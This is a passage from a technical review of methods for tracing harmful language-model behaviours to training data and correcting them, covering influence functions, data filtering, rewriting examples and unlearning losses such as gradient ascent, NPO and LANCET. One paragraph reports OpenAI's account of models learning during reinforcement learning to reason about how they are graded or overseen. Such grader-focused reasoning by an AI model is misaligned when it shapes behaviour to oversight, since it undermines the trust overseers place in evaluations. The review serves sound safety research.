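Li and colleagues blame the curvature term for part of the failure. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They argue that the Hessian then has low rank, so after damping its inverse is almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction changes almost nothing. The methods with and without curvature did perform similarly, but the argument holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with the damping. With damping of 0.1 and curvature of 10, the true inverse is about 0.1, while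 the identity approximation gives 10, a hundredfold error. Training gradients tend to lie in the high-curvature directions, so a better approximation such as EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test, could still help.

They also point out that nobody knows whether fine-tuning has converged, though the damped formula that estimates the PBRF doesn't need it to. Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful data did (0.13), yet the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 91 with the harmful data. This is less damaging than it looks, because it compares only how far the parameters moved, and an influence score also depends on the direction they moved in, through the dot product with the query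 gradient.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score every document for its influence on a set of toxic completions, then deleted the top-scoring documents and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

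Coalson and colleagues think that whole documents are too coarse a unit. A long web page may contain one toxic sentence, and common words and punctuation can give a harmless page a high score. Their method therefore subtracts the average gradient of harmless queries from that of toxic ones, and scores each token $j$ of document $i$ separately:

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\mathrm{toxic}} - \bar g_{\mathrm{safe}})^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_{ij}, \theta)$$

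The method selects tokens above the 99th percentile and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents where such tokens are dense and stopping at 2% of all tokens. Training then lowers the probability of these tokens instead of leaving them out. The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinarily trained ones, and up to three times less toxic than models treated with alignment methods such as DPO.

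Those figures reflect both finer scores and a stronger intervention, so they don't show that better tracing alone would have made deletion work. Alignment examples are also much shorter than web pages, so mixed content is probably less of a problem, though it would still arise in a long helpful reply with one insulting sentence.

### Habits that filtering did not remove

The most discouraging evidence for tracing comes from Rosser and Lee, whose *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* appeared on the Alignment Forum in July 2026. They took OLMo 3 7B as it stood before SFT and trained LoRA matrices on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the model's real SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that differed between the two models:

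- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and three other kinds of method. In the first, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) read and scored every example. The other two used activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes inside its layers as it processes text. One used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to separate responses that show the behaviour from responses that don't. The other measured how SFT had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and looked for training examples with a similar shift.

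Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. On most behaviours no method beat random removal, and filtering clearly reduced only refusal. Filtering with one probe seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely become an assistant. Filtering didn't reduce the validation of feelings, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", so a 10% cut could have removed them all.

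Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the seven behaviours, some of them more weakly, but it did not increase refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples back to the coding data, refusal returned, which is good evidence that those examples cause it. But when they stripped the bold markers from all the training data, the share of the model's answers that used bold stayed the same.

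Every example may teach these habits a little, so that no small group is responsible. Rosser and Lee lean instead towards the view that the model already had most of the habits before SFT, as part of an assistant persona that almost any chat data can bring out. Its earlier training had included instruction-following data. When they began the unfinished model's reasoning with "Okay,", its scores moved towards those of the fine-tuned model on most behaviours, but not on refusal. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from an even earlier checkpoint that had not been trained on the instruction-following data.

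This was a short exploratory project, and its model was a rough copy of the real one. It gave a usable assistant-like answer about half the time, against 98% for the published model. But the methods weren't simply broken, as a test with planted data showed. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. This mixture causes emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice or faulty work in one narrow field makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated ones. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

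| Examples removed | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Ranked by activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Ranked by probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Ranked by language model | 97% | 0.0% |

When the cause is a known block of bad data, a reader who recognises bad advice is enough. EK-FAC, the method closest to LANCET's, did little better than chance. Activation shift removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so some bad examples contributed more to the misalignment than others.

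### Harmful behaviours with a traceable cause

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice. A judge model rated about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Each figure is an average over 12 training runs, so small differences are more believable than in most of this literature.

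The scores were informative across the whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained separate models on successive tenths of the ranking, misalignment mostly fell from one tenth to the next. Training on the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

These results also show that an example's harmfulness is different from its influence on the model. In a version with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard, a safety classifier, had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, yet filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard's. A retrieval test like LinFAC's would have scored WildGuard higher.

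It isn't clear why EK-FAC did better here than for Rosser and Lee, but the queries may be part of the reason. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was above or below the average for that question. This weighting contrasts aligned with misaligned answers and cancels what they share, such as being in English. Coalson and colleagues subtracted harmless queries for a similar purpose.

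Deleting examples had only a weak effect, which matters as much as the ranking to someone planning a correction. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as training on the full set. A developer who found half of the harmful examples and only deleted them and retrained would therefore leave more than enough to cause the behaviour.

The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for bad automotive advice, and sometimes negatively for career and educational advice. Filtering by another model's scores generally worked less well, so the original model's own scores are the safer choice. Another model's scores can still be useful, though. Coalson and colleagues used a small model to find toxic tokens for models up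 to 7.5 times larger.

*Concept Influence* uses the influence formula to trace a concept instead of an output. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer and $v$ a direction among them that represents a trait, such as being "evil" in the sense of wishing people harm. The method replaces the gradient of the bad output's log-probability with the gradient of $v^\top a(x_q)$, the strength of the trait on the query $x_q$. This should make incidental words affect the results less. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept version pointed to examples about criminality and oppression.

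The experiments used four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. On all four, filtering with the concept version changed the unwanted trait more than filtering with ordinary influence functions did. Training on all of the insecure-code data gave an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, while training on only the most influential part gave about 10.

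Dropping the gradients makes the search about 20 times faster. The simplest version scores an example by $v^\top a(x,y)$, the strength of the trait in the example's activations. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It works when the training data resembles the unwanted behaviour. On the maths dataset it sometimes failed completely, presumably because wrong sums don't resemble evil behaviour. *Concept Influence* therefore recommends using gradients when the data and the behaviour come from very different domains.

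The version that needs less compute did best on a real dataset, OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the safest 5% raised it only to 0.8, with the same score for following instructions. Some of that gain may come from using less data, because harmfulness rose with the amount of data.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, is the strongest positive case, and it concerns a behaviour that nobody planted. They noticed that DPO training had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. When asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused every time, both before and after DPO. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, it still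 refused every time before DPO but complied 95% of the time afterwards.

Their method works entirely with activations, averaged over the tokens of a response. It has four steps:

1. Find prompts that bring out the change. From 8,000 generated requests, Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 where only the model after DPO complied, and only with the formatting instruction present.
2. Run both models' responses through the model from before DPO. Subtract the activations of the old response from those of the new one, and average over the 150 prompts to get a behaviour vector.
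3. For each training pair, subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the behaviour vector.

With $a(x,y)$ for the averaged activations, the score of a pair is

$$s_i = \cos\!\Big(\frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[a(x_k, y_k^{\mathrm{after}}) - a(x_k, y_k^{\mathrm{before}})\big],\;\; a(x_i, y_{w,i}) - a(x_i, y_{l,i})\Big)$$

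The vector passed a useful check before any retraining. Adding it to the pre-DPO model's activations made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when the formatting instruction was present.

Most of the top-ranked pairs involved requests for crude or explicit material, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, where the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. This is unsurprising, given that the Allen Institute had GPT-4o grade several models' responses to each prompt and used the highest-graded one as the preferred response. A grader that rewards following instructions may well favour compliance.

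Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest, out of 378,000, and repeating DPO cut the harmful response rate by 63%, measured on 120 real user prompts not used to build the vector. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient-based method reduced the rate less, though both did better than the activation method when Xiao and Aranguri removed the fewest pairs. Ranking the data by activations cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. The model kept its scores for mathematics and instruction following but refused harmless requests slightly more often.

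Dropping whole sources worked even better. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing every pair that involved the four models most strongly linked to the behaviour cut it by 84%. The best set of four came from a variant of the ranking that compares each training pair with each of the 150 prompts and keeps only the closest match.

### Changing the examples instead of deleting them

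Xiao and Aranguri also tried switching the labels, so that the refusal became the preferred response and the harmful answer the rejected one. On the same 30,000 pairs, this cut the behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for deletion, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. A switched pair trains the model to refuse, while deletion only removes training that favoured compliance.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) tests this difference more thoroughly. It studies abstention, where the model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. The researchers fine-tuned four open models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples, then used EK-FAC to score each example's influence on 300 abstaining answers. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should promote abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should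 discourage it. They then retrained each model from the same starting point after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and replacing the responses.

Deleting or doubling the traced examples had weak, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably beat doing the same to random examples, and the behaviour often moved in the wrong direction. Using larger weights or more examples didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

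Replacing the responses worked much better, although the replacements were stock sentences from a pool of 80 templates. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
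| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The random column matters most because it shows that adding 1,600 refusals in arbitrary places has fairly little effect. Rewriting the traced examples as confident answers made the models abstain less. Doubling the number of rewritten examples generally strengthened the effect, as expected if the examples cause the behaviour. The gains were largest on the kinds of question that the 300 queries covered. Precision fell somewhat. In OLMo 2 7B, rewriting the lowest-scoring examples reduced the share of abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%.

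A simple calculation suggests why rewriting an example has a much larger effect than deleting it. If an example has an influence score of −0.1 for abstention and a refusal in its place would score 0.9, deleting the example would gain 0.1, while rewriting it as a refusal would gain 1.0. When the researchers recomputed the scores with the new responses, they found a large positive shift, and the scores of examples that had discouraged abstention changed from negative to positive.

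Examples at both ends of the ranking were good candidates for rewriting, and ranking by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, worked nearly as well. So the size of a score may be more trustworthy than its sign, which matters for LANCET because it relies on the sign.

The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 7B for refusal of harmful requests. Here, the highest-scoring examples are those that should promote refusal. The figures are safety scores from 0 to 1 on three sets of harmful prompts, and higher is better.

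| Intervention | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Double the weight of the highest-scoring | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Delete the lowest-scoring | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring to refuse | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Rewrite the highest-scoring to comply | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
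| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Doubling and deletion, which should have raised these scores, slightly lowered them. Rewriting moved them in the intended direction, but much further towards harm than towards safety. Some of the damage had little to do with tracing, since rewriting random examples to comply was nearly as harmful on WildJailbreak. The safety gain also had a price. On XSTest, a check for needless refusals, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 when the highest-scoring examples taught refusal. (It fell equally far when they taught compliance, so it isn't a pure measure of over-refusal.)

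### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in where the behaviour started. Filtering worked best when a limited block of data had introduced a new behaviour, as with the planted financial advice and OLMo 2's preference pairs. It failed when the model already showed the behaviour or when almost any assistant data would bring it out. Before tracing any examples, a developer could use little compute to test whether the model showed the behaviour before alignment training and whether training on unrelated data also produces it.

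The kind of behaviour probably matters too. Filtering affected refusal but not six other behaviours, and refusal was absent from the model trained only on code. That is encouraging for safety corrections, which mostly concern when a model should refuse. But the result may not generalise far, because filtering failed on validating feelings even though Rosser and Lee thought SFT had really taught it.

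The type of intervention explains another part of the disagreement. Influence scores estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and they were least reliable when used to double or delete whole groups of examples. Where researchers compared deleting examples with reversing or rewriting the same ones, reversing or rewriting had the larger effect. Rewriting doesn't always work, however, since removing bold type changed nothing.

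These results moderately support LANCET. It trains a finished model away from the traced responses, which is closer to switching labels than to deleting examples, and its experiments use planted harmful data, where tracing has worked best. However, the earlier results all come from retraining from an earlier checkpoint. They show whether the examples helped cause a behaviour, but a correction must also undo that behaviour in a model that has already learned it.

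### Behaviours that grow during reinforcement learning

Nearly all of these methods assume a fixed list of prompts with responses. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses instead. A developer with complete logs could try to trace a behaviour to particular responses, but each response depends on what the model learned from earlier ones, and the real cause may be a grading rule applied to all of them.

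OpenAI has described one such behaviour in its o3 model and later ones. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the models reasoned more and more about how a task was graded or overseen, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. OpenAI calls this metagaming and thinks it is useful across many kinds of task. If so, models could learn it in any environment that rewards thinking about the grader, and removing a few of those environments would probably not help.

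OpenAI notes that metagaming does no harm in itself, but a harmful behaviour could grow in the same way. Developers could then skip the tracing and use the bad outputs as the forget set, though they would first have to collect them.

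## Training the model away from harmful examples

The correction has to make the responses in the forget set less likely, whether that set comes from tracing or from collected outputs. Most losses used for this move the model's parameters against the same gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each harmful response $y$. They differ in the weight that multiplies the gradient, and especially in whether that weight shrinks once the response has become rare. If it doesn't, training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the harmful response.

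### Gradient ascent

The simplest method reverses SFT. Instead of lowering the SFT loss on the forget set, it raises it, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent gives every response a gradient weight of 1, however unlikely the response already is. Its loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) slows down as the probability of the response approaches 1, because its loss cannot go below zero and its gradient shrinks.

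A language model computes a logit $z_j$ for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. One gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ on the logits lowers the logit of the harmful token $t$ by $\eta(1 - p_t)$ and raises every other logit $z_j$ by $\eta p_j$. The problem is that the decrease in the harmful token's logit grows towards its maximum, $\eta$, as $p_t$ falls towards zero.

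The effect on the other tokens is worse. Suppose the harmful token has a probability of 1% and three others have 60%, 30% and 9%. A step with $\eta = 1$ changes these to about 0.2%, 68%, 25% and 6%. The harmful token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained eight, mostly from harmless alternatives. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it is stronger the less likely the suppressed response already is. Gradient ascent therefore does the most damage after it has already made the harmful response unlikely.

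Many steps of gradient ascent can leave a model repeating one word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.2 1B and then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. The model answered "always always always" and so on. This answer got a perfect score on three standard measures of forgetting because it had nothing in common with the original answer.

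TOFU is a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. A statistical test checks whether the result differs from a model retrained without that data, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent quickly drove a model's utility on this benchmark to zero. Forgetting improved briefly, then worsened as the model moved past the retrained one and began to produce gibberish. Stopping early is possible in principle, but the best stopping point, which was the sixth gradient step on the 1% task, varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

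### Yao, Xu and Liu's method

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to use gradient ascent to remove harmful behaviour from language models. They chose it because it needs only bad outputs, which developers can collect cheaply through user reports and adversarial testing. If a model answers "gun" or "poison" to a question about hurting people, a developer can lower the probability of those words without knowing what a good answer would be. They also expected large models to tolerate this crude method better than small ones.

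In the first experiments, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful responses had risen above 60 after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, but the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it produced nonsense on ordinary questions as well. The loss on the forget set is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, because a model can assign almost no probability to one insult and still produce another.

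The full method adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \varepsilon_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \varepsilon_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{random}} \mid x)\big] \;+\; \varepsilon_3\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term applies gradient ascent to the loss on harmful responses. The second trains the model to answer harmful prompts with unrelated responses from a harmless dataset, and the third keeps the model close to the original on ordinary prompts. The gradient weight on the harmful response stays constant at $\varepsilon_1$, so stability depends on the other two terms being strong enough to counteract the first.

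Yao and colleagues tested three models that gave harmful answers to about half of a set of harmful prompts. Training reduced this share on unseen prompts to between 1% and 4% without the random responses and to between 3% and 7% with them, but the new answers were mostly blank space or meaningless strings. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that nothing better is possible without examples of good answers and that stopping harm should come first. This standard is hard to apply to a finished assistant, which should decline a harmful request in words.

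On ordinary prompts, the random responses raised the reward model's score for all three models, but brought the answers closer to the original model's for only one.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues wanted a loss that would let go of a response once the model had mostly forgotten it. They took the DPO loss and deleted the preferred response, leaving only the rejected one. With $h$ for the log-ratio of a harmful response and the original model as the reference, negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

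$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta h)\big], \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\big[\,2\sigma(\beta h)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

At the start, $h = 0$ and the weight $2\sigma(\beta h)$ is 1, as in gradient ascent. As the response becomes less likely, $h$ falls and the weight shrinks towards zero. The loss cannot go below zero.

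Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied a simple case, logistic regression on forget examples that have little in common. They proved that the model's distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The protection depends on $\beta$. At a log-ratio of −5, the weight is about 0.013 with $\beta = 1$ but 0.755 with $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

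A large $\beta$ can stop training too early on long responses, because the log-ratio adds up over all the tokens. In a 100-token reply, a log-ratio of −5 means that each token has become only about 5% less likely on average. The exact reply is now 148 times less likely, but the model could easily produce something close to it. With $\beta = 1$, training would nearly stop at this point. Long responses therefore need a smaller $\beta$, which keeps training close to full strength for longer.

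On TOFU, with Llama 2 7B, only versions of NPO passed the forgetting test on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with training on a retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility. These are good results for a small change to the loss, but they concern facts about invented people, and a harmful behaviour has no comparable fixed list of answers to forget.

Later work has mostly moved the weighting from whole responses to single tokens. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) traces the trouble with gradient ascent to the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, in which dividing by $p$ gives the most attention to tokens that training has already suppressed. Its remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by a power of the token's current probability:

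$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\Big[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha} \log p_i\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given the tokens before it, and the factor $p_i^\alpha$ is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. When $\alpha = 1$, this factor exactly cancels the division by $p_i$.

In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object to NPO's fixed reference model. NPO gives every response the same weight at the start, however likely the original model is to produce it, and the comparison with the reference becomes less informative as the model moves away from its starting point. They replace the reference probability with $1 - p_i$, so the weight on a token becomes $\beta\, \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\big)$. When $\beta = 1$, this weight simplifies to $p_i$ and, apart from an adjustment for length, the method has the same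 gradient as weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 1$, although the two methods were derived from quite different arguments.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, choose which tokens to suppress. They hide the nouns in a question, measure how much the probability of each token in the answer changes, and combine this with the model's uncertainty at that token to get a score. The loss applies most strongly, or only, to the highest-scoring tokens. Sparing the rest makes sense because a harmful reply is largely ordinary grammar. But hiding nouns is a way to find tokens that carry facts, and it may miss the ones that make a reply insulting.

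### Proximal Bregman unlearning

The proximal Bregman objective, which defines what an influence score estimates, can also serve as a correction loss. Giving the example $z_m$ a negative weight turns it into

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;+\; |\varepsilon| \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x_m) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

The middle term is gradient ascent with a constant weight of $|\varepsilon|$. The other two keep the model's predictions and parameters close to their original values. Zhang and colleagues used this loss for two of the methods they compared with LANCET. PBO chooses the examples to forget by shared words (TF-IDF), and proximal Bregman unlearning (PBU) chooses them with EK-FAC.

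Any stability comes from the restraining terms. If the log-probability fell linearly with slope $g$ as the parameters moved, the last term alone would stop them at a distance of $|\varepsilon| g / \lambda$. Deep networks do not behave so simply, but the formula shows that the parameters can move far if $\lambda$ is too low. LANCET keeps both restraining terms and replaces the middle term.

### LANCET's correction term

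LANCET trains on pairs. Each pair has one example $z^+$ with a positive influence score, which promotes the bad output, and one example $z^-$ with a negative score, which inhibits it. (The plus sign therefore marks the harmful side.) Zhang and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and use the negated influence score as the reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-I(z) - \beta\, h(z)\big]$$

As written, the objective averages over the selected training examples. To match RLHF, it has to average over the model's own responses. If the examples and their scores were fixed, the first term would be constant, so training would make every selected example less likely, including the good ones.

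Read as RLHF, the objective has the same kind of exact solution as in DPO, which gives $-I(z) = \beta h(z) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability of preferring the inhibiting example to the promoting one:

$$P(z^- \succ z^+) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,[h(z^-) - h(z^+)] + \beta\,[\log Z(x^-) - \log Z(x^+)]\Big)$$

LANCET's loss departs from this formula in two ways. It drops the $Z$ terms, and it replaces the shared $\beta$ with each example's own influence score:

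$$u = I(z^+)\, h(z^+) + I(z^-)\, h(z^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COR}} = -\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big]$$

Since $I(z^-)$ is negative, $u$ falls when the promoting response becomes less likely or the inhibiting one more likely. Suppose the promoting response scores 0.8 and the inhibiting one −0.5. If training lowers the first log-ratio to −5 and raises the second to 2, then $u = 0.8 \times (-5) - 0.5 \times 2 = -5$. With $\varepsilon = +1$, training raises $u$ and strengthens the bad behaviour. For correction, Zhang and colleagues set $\varepsilon = -1$ so that training lowers $u$.

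LANCET chooses examples by their influence scores. Raw scores can be very large, so it divides them by the largest absolute score, which puts them between −1 and 1. It then keeps an example if $1 - |I(z)| < \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a random draw from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of large values. Zhang and colleagues take this rule from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which used it to filter web pages by quality. Examples with scores closer to 1 or −1 are more likely to pass, but examples with scores near 0 occasionally pass too. Zhang and colleagues do not give their shape parameter, but with GPT-3's value of 9, an example with a score of 0.9 would pass about 42% of the time and one with a score of 0.5 about 3% of the time.

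The rule suits influence scores because a few examples usually account for much of the total. A simpler alternative is to take the top $K$ examples. If $K$ is too large, the extra examples have little effect on $u$ because their scores are near zero. An example whose score has the wrong sign is more dangerous, because LANCET will train the model in the wrong direction on it.

LANCET can pair responses to different prompts, such as a question about getting away with a hate crime and one about framing someone, but the $Z$ terms cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pairing different prompts is the main difference from DPO and defend it with their results.

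Omitting the $Z$ terms can make training overshoot, as a small example with $\beta = 1$ shows. On prompt A, the original model gives a harmful answer with score 1 half the time and a neutral answer with score 0 otherwise. On prompt B, it gives a good answer with score −1 half the time and a neutral one otherwise. The exact solution lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 50% to 27%, a log-ratio of −0.62, and raises that of the good answer from 50% to 73%, a log-ratio of 0.38. The gap between the log-ratios is 1. Without the $Z$ terms, the formula implies a gap of 2, the difference between the rewards, so training towards it would push the log-ratios too far apart.

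Using the influence scores as $\beta$ causes a further mismatch. In the exact solution, a higher score means a larger change in the log-ratio, whereas in DPO a higher $\beta$ makes training stop sooner. If LANCET's loss faded as DPO's does, an example with a score of 1 would get a strong push at first but would stop moving well before an example with a score of 0.1. Using a single $\beta$ inside the logarithm and weighting the pairs by their scores outside it would avoid this.

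The loss is therefore a reasonable heuristic, but DPO's guarantees do not apply to it. It makes harmful responses less likely and good ones more likely, with a stronger effect where the influence is greater. That may well be enough to correct a model if training is stable.

### Does LANCET avoid gradient ascent?

Zhang and colleagues say that LANCET avoids gradient ascent and that this keeps training stable. The printed formula points the other way. With $\varepsilon = -1$ the loss becomes $\log \sigma(u)$, which has no lower bound. Its gradient is

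$$\sigma(-u)\,\Big[I(z^+)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x^+) + I(z^-)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x^-)\Big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is 0.5 at the start and rises towards 1 as $u$ falls. Once $u$ is well below zero, $\log \sigma(u)$ is almost equal to $u$. Training then amounts to gradient ascent on the harmful response plus SFT on the good one, each scaled by its influence score.

The problem comes from how the loss is reversed. With $\varepsilon = +1$, the loss has the usual DPO form, $-\log \sigma(u)$, which is bounded below by zero but trains the model towards the harmful behaviour. Swapping the two examples reverses the training direction and gives $-\log \sigma(-u)$, which is still bounded below, whereas changing the sign of the whole loss gives $\log \sigma(u)$, which has no lower bound. Changing the sign of the SFT loss likewise gives gradient ascent.

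The AAAI version of Zhang and colleagues' paper has the same formula, $\varepsilon$ setting and claim about gradient ascent. Neither version links to code that would show which form the experiments used, so the formula could be a misprint. *CALIBURN*, by Yang and colleagues, contains both forms. They first state their objective as minimising $\log \sigma(u)$, with a different $u$, but they train with the loss $-\log(1 - \sigma(u))$, which equals $-\log \sigma(-u)$.

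The table compares the gradient weights at the start and after training has lowered the harmful response's value to −5. This value is the log-ratio for gradient ascent and NPO, and $u$ for the two forms of LANCET's loss. The last column shows what the value would be after 10,000 steps if each step lowered it by a hundredth of the current weight.

| Loss | Weight at 0 | Weight at −5 | Value after 10,000 steps |
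|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| LANCET as printed, $\log \sigma(u)$ | 0.5 | 0.993 | −99 |
| Bounded form, $-\log \sigma(-u)$ | 0.5 | 0.007 | −4.6 |
| NPO, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 0.013 | −5.3 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.755 | −29 |

Gradient ascent has a weight of 1, so it still pushes at full strength against a response that is already 148 times rarer than before. The LANCET loss as printed has a weight of 0.993, which is twice its starting weight and practically the same as gradient ascent. The bounded form's weight has fallen to 0.007, about one seventy-fifth of its initial value, so even weak restraining terms can now stop the model from changing further. NPO with $\beta = 1$ has weakened by the same proportion, and its weight is larger than the bounded form's only because its formula includes a factor of 2.

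The two forms of LANCET's loss have the same gradient at $u = 0$, so they would behave similarly early in training. Zhang and colleagues plot the average probability of the influence queries, which rises with $\varepsilon = +1$ and falls with $\varepsilon = -1$. Both forms would produce that pattern, so the plot doesn't show which one they used.

Zhang and colleagues' corrected models did not collapse, but this doesn't settle whether they used the printed loss either. The complete LANCET loss includes the Bregman and proximity terms, and each batch had 24 examples for preserving behaviour and 8 for changing it. They also trained for 4,000 steps and then kept the checkpoint with the best balance of helpfulness and harmfulness on validation data. This is a form of early stopping, so a later collapse would not appear in their results. If they did use the printed loss, the stability came from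 these safeguards. Anyone reimplementing LANCET would be safer with $-\log \sigma(-u)$.

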